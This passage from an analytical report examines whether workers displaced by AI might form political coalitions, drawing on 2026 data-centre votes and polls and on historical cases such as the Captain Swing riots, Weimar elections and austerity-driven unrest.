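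Other evidence suggests that the issue did help some Democrats. Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio by about five points after calling his Republican opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers". According to Lundry, a memo from the Republicans' Senate campaign committee reportedly called data centres an anchor around Husted's neck. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres also took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans.

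But Democrats did well almost everywhere in 2026. The libertarian magazine Reason argued that it was a "data center election", but acknowledged that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. It suggested that candidates of both parties had turned against data centres, which made it hard for Democrats to stand out. Alternatively, Democrats in difficult seats may have been more willing to try the message. Either way, the comparison doesn't clearly show a bloc that rewarded candidates for opposing data centres.

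Voters may be moving towards the Democrats on this issue. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports that a poll for the environmental group Climate Power found a 21-point Democratic advantage on AI data centres among voters in battleground areas. An NBC poll in March had found the parties almost level on AI in general. The two polls don't measure a trend, because their questions differed and Climate Power has an interest in the result. But if voters come to see opposition to data centres as a Democratic position, conservative opponents could face the same problem as the Populists in 1896, when a major party took over the Populists' main demand.

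### Electricity bills more than jobs

Most of the people who voted against data centres were not displaced workers voting about their jobs. When TrueDot asked what worried voters most about data centres, 23% chose higher electricity bills, 15% harms from AI, 15% strain on the power grid and 13% water use. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) adds noise and the amount of land the buildings occupy. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) emphasises utility costs and pollution, which Black environmental organisers had campaigned about for years.

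Lundry argues that data centres were the part of the rising cost of living that people could vote against. A town can refuse to rezone land for a data centre, whereas voters have no direct say over grocery prices. In a Texas poll, 76% of voters expected a new local data centre to raise their electricity bill. Some of the anger was about being ignored. In the TrueDot survey, 28% said that politicians not listening had affected their vote, compared with 23% who mentioned the data centres themselves.

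A poll by Stockton University in New Jersey offers a rough way to separate local concerns from general ones. Respondents were evenly divided on data centres nationally, with 40% opposed, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% in their own town. People who oppose data centres because AI takes jobs have nearly as much reason to oppose one in another state, since software that runs in Ohio can replace a clerk in New Jersey. The extra 25 points for their own town therefore probably reflect local concerns such as noise and land use. Job loss may matter more to the 40% who oppose data centres nationally, but they could also be thinking of national electricity prices or the climate.

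Fears about work may still contribute to the opposition. In Buchanan's focus groups, people called data centres "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works". Persily thought that wider anxiety about AI influenced how people saw the buildings, and that AI executives' warnings of job losses had increased that anxiety. Mamo heard young union members in Michigan worry that AI would eliminate the careers they were training for. These anecdotes can't show how many votes such fears accounted for.

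The campaign against data centres therefore looks more like a coalition of neighbours and electricity customers than one of displaced workers, though some members also fear for their jobs. It shows that left and right can act together against a technology company, but not that they would support the same help for unemployed people. A developer could also satisfy some of the campaign's members by paying for new power lines or moving to an industrial site, but neither concession would help someone who had lost a job to AI.

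### Industry money and the Republican split

AI companies and investors have sought allies in both parties. According to Mills, the political network Leading the Future started in August 2025 with roughly $100 million from backers including Silicon Valley investors and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. Its affiliated groups supported both Democrats and Republicans. Nick Penniman, head of the political reform group Issue One, expected the industry to "play both sides of the aisle as much as possible" to avoid strict regulation.

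As Mancur Olson's theory predicts, a few rich investors can raise such sums far more easily than thousands of displaced workers could. By funding both parties, the industry can also make supporting regulation risky for any politician, since an opponent from either party might receive its money. The local votes don't show that this strategy failed, because donors who support friendly candidates for Congress are trying to influence national rules and may care little about a referendum in one Ohio township.

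Republicans are divided over AI, and money alone can't end the division. Trump has consistently promoted AI and data centres, and his party's alliance with technology investors gives it a reason to agree with him. But Bannon has said that Americans will not be "supplicants to the oligarchs", and Kremer's group, Humans First, planned a 35-stop bus tour called "Data Center Revolt". Most Republican voters don't want a data centre nearby. Bannon's position is unusual internationally, since radical-right members of other countries' parliaments have mostly welcomed AI.

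So far the investors have been winning this dispute. In September, when leaders of AI companies called for a slowdown, Trump replied that they were exaggerating the danger and that "whoever wins AI, wins". Bannon prefers executive action, so he depends on a president who disagrees with him. Republicans who oppose data centres have shown little willingness to vote for Democrats over the issue.

Primary elections could give these Republicans more influence. A conservative can vote against a candidate who supports AI companies and still vote Republican in the general election. Trump cannot run again in 2028, so the party will have to choose a new candidate, and one who opposed the AI industry might attract many voters. But that would help a cross-party coalition only if the candidate were also willing to work with Democrats on AI.

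### How close this comes to a lasting coalition

The Pro-Human alliance has been public only since March, and the midterms were its first national election. The Assembly launched a coalition of more than 50 organisations that will lobby state legislatures in January 2027. If conservative and progressive members still lobby for the same bills then, the alliance will have survived one national election, which a lasting coalition must do, though a presidential election would be a harder test.

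The alliance has yet to face a dispute over anything other than AI. Even its serious disagreement over China is about how to control the technology. A dispute over deportations would be a better test of the alliance's strength, particularly if Blackburn or Bannon campaigned for a policy that threatened union members. The unions would then have to decide whether cooperation on AI was worth angering their own supporters.

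The local majorities against data centres are too scattered to count as a single organisation. Many of them may disappear once the developer leaves, although Wilmington's residents still voted after their developer's deal had reportedly collapsed. There is little evidence of a national voting bloc, because few people rank AI as their top issue and most Republican opponents of data centres stayed with their party.

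All of this happened while American unemployment was around 4%, so it can't show what displaced workers would do if there were many more of them. Mass layoffs might bring them into the existing alliance and make income support one of its main demands, but might also expose how little its members agree about who should pay. The AFL-CIO plans to make AI a major issue in the 2028 campaign, but Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026) reports that the federation thinks neither party has an adequate plan to protect workers. If one party produces a plan before then, conservative and progressive workers may have to choose between that plan and their usual party for the first time.

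## Possible outcomes and their effect on political stability

Stability or unrest could follow whether or not displaced workers form a lasting coalition. The Ten Hours movement united Tories and radicals and won its law peacefully. North Carolina's fusion government was just as broad, but its success provoked its opponents into a violent coup. People who never form a coalition may do very little, like the villagers of Marienthal, or they may fight one another in the streets, as many Germans did in the early 1930s.

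### Four scenarios

If AI displaces many more people, their politics could develop in at least four ways.

| Scenario | Conditions that favour it | Early signs | Main risk to stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-ideological reform coalition | Both parties' voters lose work at about the same time, and unions or churches recruit them | Members of both parties sponsor the same income-support bill, and the alliance survives a row over immigration | Opponents refuse to accept its victories |
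| Absorption by one party | Most of the displaced already support one party, or one party makes them a credible offer first | People in the same occupation increasingly disagree about AI along party lines | Low, though each new government may reverse the last one's policy |
| Rival populisms of left and right | Displaced workers blame different culprits, and the established parties seem to have failed them all | Outsiders on both sides gain votes in places that are losing jobs | Deadlock in the legislature and violence between the two camps |
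| Withdrawal from politics | People lose work slowly and separately, often before their careers have begun | Turnout and membership of unions and parties fall among people without work | Low at first, but an extremist may later win over the people who stopped voting |

These scenarios can overlap or follow one another, and the United States already shows early signs of two. The organisations behind the Pro-Human Assembly plan to lobby together in January 2027, which could be the start of a reform coalition. But Democrats and Republicans have also begun to differ more in how much they fear for their own jobs, which favours absorption.

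### The Luddites and the riots of 1830

The best-known resistance to labour-saving machines came from people who could not vote. In 1811, textile workers in Nottinghamshire began to break knitting frames that their employers used to make cheaper, poorer goods. They signed threatening letters with the name of an imaginary leader, Ned Ludd. Cloth finishers in Yorkshire and weavers in Lancashire took up the tactic in 1812. Some knitters also asked Parliament to regulate their trade, but the House of Lords rejected the resulting bill. Parliament had meanwhile made frame-breaking punishable by death. The government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the affected counties, and in January 1813 the authorities at York hanged 17 men.

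Repression ended most of the machine-breaking, but not the dispute over factories. Less than twenty years later, workers in the same part of Yorkshire set up the first Short Time Committees, and they now had Tory allies and a bill in Parliament.

The Captain Swing riots, the largest wave of unrest in English history, provide better evidence of how much machines themselves mattered than the Luddite protests, which left little. Between 1830 and 1832, farm workers and village craftsmen committed more than 3,000 acts of unrest, including arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on the authorities. Many of them attacked threshing machines, which separate grain from its husks. Threshing by hand had provided up to half of a farm labourer's winter income. With a horse-powered machine, one worker could do the work of five.

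Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, used newspaper advertisements and agricultural surveys to identify which parishes had threshing machines. Among 9,674 parishes, the probability of a riot was 13.6% where they found no machine and 26.1% where they found at least one. This comparison alone does not show that machines caused riots. For example, farmers may have avoided buying machines where labourers were already angry, in which case the comparison would understate the machines' effect.

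Caprettini and Voth dealt with this problem by comparing parishes with different soils. Wheat was the only grain that farmers could profitably thresh by machine, and it was hard to grow on Britain's heavy clay. The soil therefore affected how many machines a parish had, but probably had little direct effect on how angry its labourers were. Parishes with only heavy soil had about half as many machines and about half as many riots as parishes with no heavy soil. Before the machines spread, the two kinds of parish had similar levels of unrest.

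The size of the effect is much less certain. In the simple comparison, each extra machine was associated with about 0.4 more riots, but the method based on soil gives 6.4. Caprettini and Voth think the simple figure is too low, partly because their records miss most of the machines. Rioters attacked threshers in 320 parishes, and only 36 of those parishes had appeared in the advertisements. But the higher figure can't be literally correct either, because at that rate the roughly 600 machines in the data would have caused more than 3,800 riots, and the data contain only about 3,000.

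Machines also had less effect where people had other ways to earn a living. In the half of parishes closer to manufacturing towns, the association between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the other half, probably because labourers could move to the towns for work. The association was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which labourers had kept animals. These two results are more tentative, because the method based on soil did not work well in the smaller samples. They still suggest a reason to worry about AI, because an accountant who loses work to software in Leeds cannot escape it by moving to Manchester, where firms will have the same software.

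Besides the machines, a poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium contributed to the riots. The army put down the unrest, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, though the authorities commuted most of them. Caprettini and Voth cite research suggesting that the riots helped bring about the institutional reforms that followed. But the Reform Act of 1832 mainly gave the vote to middle-class men rather than to the labourers who had rioted.

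### Two extremes in Weimar Germany

The labourers of 1830 had all lost the same winter work, but Germans in the Depression suffered different kinds of loss, which helped send them to opposite extremes. *Ordinary Economic Voting Behavior in the Extraordinary Election of Adolf Hitler* (King, Rosen and colleagues, 2008) covers the elections from 1924 to 1933. The German economy shrank by more than a quarter between 1929 and 1932. The Nazis' support rose from less than 3% of eligible voters in December 1924 to 31% in July 1932.

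Most social groups moved towards the Nazis by similar amounts, as tends to happen in any large electoral swing, with two exceptions. The unemployed gave the Nazis less support than the country as a whole. Those who turned against the government mostly voted for the Communists, though in Protestant areas some chose the Social Democrats. The Nazis did best among people whom King and colleagues call the working poor, such as shopkeepers, craftsmen, small farmers, servants and people who worked for their relatives. These people had lost income but were unlikely to lose their jobs. Unemployment benefits did little for them, and the Communists threatened to take what property they had, whereas the Nazis promised to protect small businesses and restore the economy.

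Because the ballot was secret, King and colleagues had to use local totals to infer how each group voted. If 600 of a district's 1,000 voters chose the Nazis and 700 were self-employed, then at least 300 self-employed people must have voted for the Nazis, because the other parties received only 400 votes. The researchers combined limits like this with statistical patterns across 681 districts. The method leaves a lot of uncertainty. Its estimate that more than 90% of self-employed people in some Protestant areas voted for the Nazis in July 1932, for instance, is hard to believe as an exact figure. The contrast between the two groups is more credible than the estimate for either one.

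AI could divide people in a similar way. A clerk who loses her job at an insurer to software needs an income. The owner of a small translation agency may lose most of her customers to the same kind of software without becoming unemployed, and she may care more about lower taxes or protection from large technology firms. If one party addresses only the clerk's concerns and another only the owner's, the two people could become political opponents even though AI harmed them both.

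The election of July 1932 also shows how rival extremist parties can paralyse a government without cooperating. The Nazis won 230 of the 608 seats in parliament and the Communists won 89, which together made 319, 14 more than a majority. This negative coalition could vote down any chancellor or overturn the emergency decrees chancellors had been using to govern, but it could not form a government because each party wanted to destroy the other. In September, parliament passed a Communist motion of no confidence in Franz von Papen's government by 512 votes to 42. In November, both parties supported a strike by Berlin's transport workers.

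Deadlock among a divided public weakened the Weimar Republic and made democratic government very difficult, but a few powerful people chose to end it by making Hitler chancellor. The Nazis had lost votes in the election of November 1932. President Hindenburg appointed Hitler two months later because conservatives around the president thought they could use the Nazis' support and control their leader.

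Former non-voters contributed to the Nazis' rise. King and colleagues estimate that in Protestant areas, about half of the people who had stayed at home or backed small parties in 1930 voted for the Nazis in July 1932, compared with only 15% to 20% in Catholic areas. If many displaced workers stop voting, politics may therefore stay calm only until a new party gives them a reason to vote again.

The difference between the two kinds of area also shows the value of existing organisations. The Catholic Church urged people not to vote for the Nazis and had close ties to the Centre Party and local welfare programmes. Catholic servants and farm workers mostly stayed with the Centre Party, though self-employed Catholics were less likely to. Churches and unions that help displaced workers today might make extremists less attractive to them, even if they never bring left and right together.

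### Financial crises and spending cuts

Germany in 1932 was an extreme case. In *Going to extremes*, Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2016) looked for a more general pattern in more than 800 elections in 20 rich democracies between 1870 and 2014. After a financial crisis, far-right parties' share of the vote rose by about 30% on average (from 6% to roughly 8%, for example). The far left did not gain as much.

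*The political aftermath of financial crises* (2015), the same researchers' summary of an earlier version of their paper, reports that anti-government demonstrations almost tripled and riots doubled in the five years after a financial crisis compared with the five years before. Governments' majorities shrank and more parties entered parliament. Most of these effects had disappeared ten years after the crisis.

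Ordinary recessions had little or no such effect, and even very deep ones had much less of an effect without a financial crisis. Funke and colleagues suggest that people may excuse a recession caused by a war or high oil prices, but see a banking crisis as the result of greed and bad policy. Governments also tend to rescue the banks, which makes many people angrier. The study did not test this explanation directly, but if it is right, what people believe about the cause of AI job loss could matter as much as its scale. Workers might react as they do to a recession if they saw the job loss as the unavoidable result of progress, but more as they do to a banking crisis if they thought a few companies had grown rich at their expense with the government's help.

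A government's response to a shock can also provoke unrest. Ponticelli and Voth, in *Austerity and anarchy*, compared public spending with the number of demonstrations, riots, general strikes, assassinations and attempted revolutions in 24 European countries from 1919 to 2008. Countries averaged fewer than 1.4 incidents in years when spending rose, 2.7 when governments cut it by more than 3% of GDP, and about 4 when they cut it by 5% or more. Tax rises had little effect.

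Recessions can cause both spending cuts and protests, so Ponticelli and Voth also controlled for economic growth and used cuts that governments seemed to have copied from their neighbours. The link remained but was modest. In their basic estimate, a cut of 2.5% of GDP was associated with 0.16 more incidents a year for every 10 million people, or about one more a year in a country of 80 million.

The protest figures in both studies come from the same collection of newspaper reports, so the studies are not fully independent evidence. The figures also include peaceful demonstrations, which are an accepted way to settle a conflict. The link between cuts and unrest appeared in democracies but was weak in more autocratic countries, where protest is more dangerous. An increase in protest alone is therefore a poor measure of instability. It matters more whether people turn to violence and whether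 governments and their opponents still accept the same rules.

If AI reduced employment, governments that rely on wage taxes could lose revenue just as more people needed income support. Based on the findings, cutting benefits in response would risk more unrest than raising other taxes.

### Unemployment during a boom

Apart from the threshing machines, all these cases involved an economy in trouble. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, by the political scientist Andrew Hall, considers a future in which AI puts people out of work while the economy grows quickly. The unemployed would then be angry about being left out of a boom, and might support policies that stopped it. Hall also thinks the New Deal was possible partly because the Depression had weakened the financial elite. In an AI boom, the people who would have to pay for a new settlement would be richer and more powerful than before.

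Hall's essay combines estimates from past elections with a good deal of speculation, most of which he acknowledges.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| One more point of unemployment costs the president's party about one point of the vote | Data from past elections, mostly from times when the economy shrank as unemployment rose |
| A populist backlash begins when unemployment rises by two points and people blame AI | A guess, with a threshold that Hall calls arbitrary |
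| A rise of five or six points before 2028 would bring the Republicans a crushing defeat | An extrapolation from the same election data |
| Unemployment of 10% to 20% could transform the parties as the New Deal did | Conjecture, with only the Depression as a guide |
| Displaced workers will demand far more than AI companies have offered | An inference from what left-wing populists already demand |

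Even the first claim is uncertain for the 2030s, because voters now punish governments less for a weak economy than they did when fewer people were firmly attached to a party. It also gives no reason to expect a sudden change when unemployment rises by two points. If the government loses one point of the vote for each point of unemployment, its losses grow steadily. A two-point loss could easily change the winner of a close election, but a change of government is a normal part of democracy. Hall uses "backlash" to mean something stronger, namely demands for specific policies to punish AI companies.

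Hall saw no such backlash when he wrote in May 2026. Since then, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar have proposed a ban on superintelligent AI, and dozens of towns and counties have voted against data centres, all with unemployment close to 4%. This is some evidence against the idea that people will make radical demands only after unemployment rises. But the proposed ban was mainly about losing control of AI, and many of the local votes were about electricity bills. Hall could still be right that people won't make demands about jobs until jobs are lost.

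OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund and a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, and Anthropic has suggested help for displaced workers modelled on the aid available to Americans who lose jobs to imports. Hall doubts that such offers can prevent a backlash. He argues that lasting settlements in the United States came out of conflict, and that few people will trust one written by the companies responsible for their losses. Otto von Bismarck's social insurance is a partial counterexample, since he introduced it from above in Germany in the 1880s and it outlasted him. But he was also responding to pressure, from a growing socialist movement that he wanted to weaken.

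Hall would rather companies committed in advance to share profits and compensate workers if measured unemployment reaches a certain level. This would avoid a long argument during a crisis. But the unemployment rate might be the wrong measure. The American rate fell in November 2026 even as the economy lost jobs. The rate excludes people who have stopped looking for work, so if displaced workers gave up looking, the payments might never start. The share of working-age adults with a job would be a safer trigger, although it also falls when more people study or retire early.

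### Attacks linked to opposition to AI

Some people have already used violence, apparently out of hostility to AI. Authorities said that in April 2026 a man threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and set fire to a gate (Associated Press, *Suspect in Molotov attack at Sam Altman’s California home set to appear*). Less than an hour later, they said, he went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. The accused, a 20-year-old from Texas, pleaded not guilty in May to attempted murder and attempted arson (Newsday, 2026). He also faces federal charges. In July the court scheduled his preliminary hearing, and more information about his mental health came out (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026).

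Local politicians have been targets too. In Indianapolis, someone fired 13 shots into the home of a city councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note that read "No Data Centers". In September, *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) described threats against officials in other places and the arrest of residents at public meetings. An arrest at a meeting does not necessarily mean that someone was violent, since police can also remove people for refusing to stop speaking.

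These incidents are serious for the people involved, but they are not evidence of mass unrest, because they are few and nothing in the reports shows that displaced workers carried them out. By comparison, the Captain Swing riots involved thousands of attacks in a country with far fewer people than the United States has now. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research group, says that many organisations critical of AI distanced themselves from the attack on Altman's home and from violence in general.

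The political scientist Yannick Veilleux-Lepage thinks AI is creating conditions like those in which political violence has begun before. He also expects better security to shift the danger to other targets. Wilkins's *If AI Causes a Mass Unemployment Crisis* quotes Veilleux-Lepage's warning that if executives become harder to reach, attackers may turn to researchers, power substations or the local officials who approved a data centre. The warning covers possible targets but not how many attacks to expect.

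Fear of job loss could contribute to violence before many people have lost their jobs. The Soufan Center (2025) suggested that beliefs about AI's effects on employment may matter more than the actual effects. In online discussions of data centres, its researchers often found calls to destroy the buildings before they destroyed people's livelihoods. But very few people who write such things online act on them. The group also mentions that protesters burned a data centre in Kathmandu, Nepal, in 2025. They were angry about corruption and inequality, and the building did not run AI, so the case mainly shows that a data centre can become a target in unrest that began for other reasons.

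Even a few attacks could make a broad coalition harder to hold together. Richard Oastler's calls to arms drove Tories away from his campaigns in the 1830s, and a conservative church might leave an alliance against AI if opponents could link the alliance to arson. Governments could also use the attacks to discredit peaceful critics. Veilleux-Lepage and another researcher, Lubrano, told The National (2026) that people should not confuse calls for regulation or organised opposition to data centres with extremism. Lubrano thought listening to people's concerns could make extremism less likely.

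### Speed, income support and trust in elections

The speed of job loss affects whether displaced workers organise together and whether they have time to adapt. If employers go on leaving vacancies unfilled, workers are more likely to withdraw from politics than to revolt. Rival populists and a reform coalition would both find it easier to organise around a sudden wave of layoffs.

Sudden losses would also leave little time to pass new laws. Congress spent three years on Nixon's Family Assistance Plan without enacting it, and Italy took ten months to start paying its citizens' income even with the policy's supporters in government. If AI eliminated several million jobs in a year, many people would use up their savings before a new programme reached them. Existing unemployment insurance could pay people sooner, but it would not help graduates who had never had a job.

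**Income support** gives displaced workers less reason to take risks. Voth told the American Economic Association that as technology destroys more jobs, it becomes more important for welfare to compensate the people who lose out, and that unrest is much more likely otherwise. His study of threshing machines did not test this. England already had poor relief in 1830, and Caprettini and Voth lacked the data to measure how much discontent with it contributed to the riots. More direct evidence, from spending cuts, suggests that taking support away is especially dangerous. Germany dismantled much of its unemployment insurance between 1930 and 1932, while the Communists and Nazis were gaining votes.

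Financial support could also change which scenario follows. Payments that last for years may create a cross-party group that defends them, as pensions did. Short-term, means-tested payments are more likely to divide displaced workers into those who qualify and those who don't. People who can pay their rent also have more time to look for a political solution, although money would not replace everything that work provides.

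**Trust in elections** affects what people do when they lose. A coalition that accepts its defeat can try again in two or four years. If its members think the count was rigged, or that AI companies control both parties, they have less reason to vote and perhaps more reason to consider force. Job loss may weaken this trust when it matters most, since Anelli and colleagues found that Europeans more exposed to robots were less satisfied with democracy. Germany's parliamentary system was also still new in 1932, and few voters were very loyal to it.

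Stability also depends on the losing side accepting election results, which the mob in Wilmington did not do. If a coalition of displaced workers won heavy taxes on AI companies, the greatest danger to stability might come from people with a lot to lose and the means to resist.
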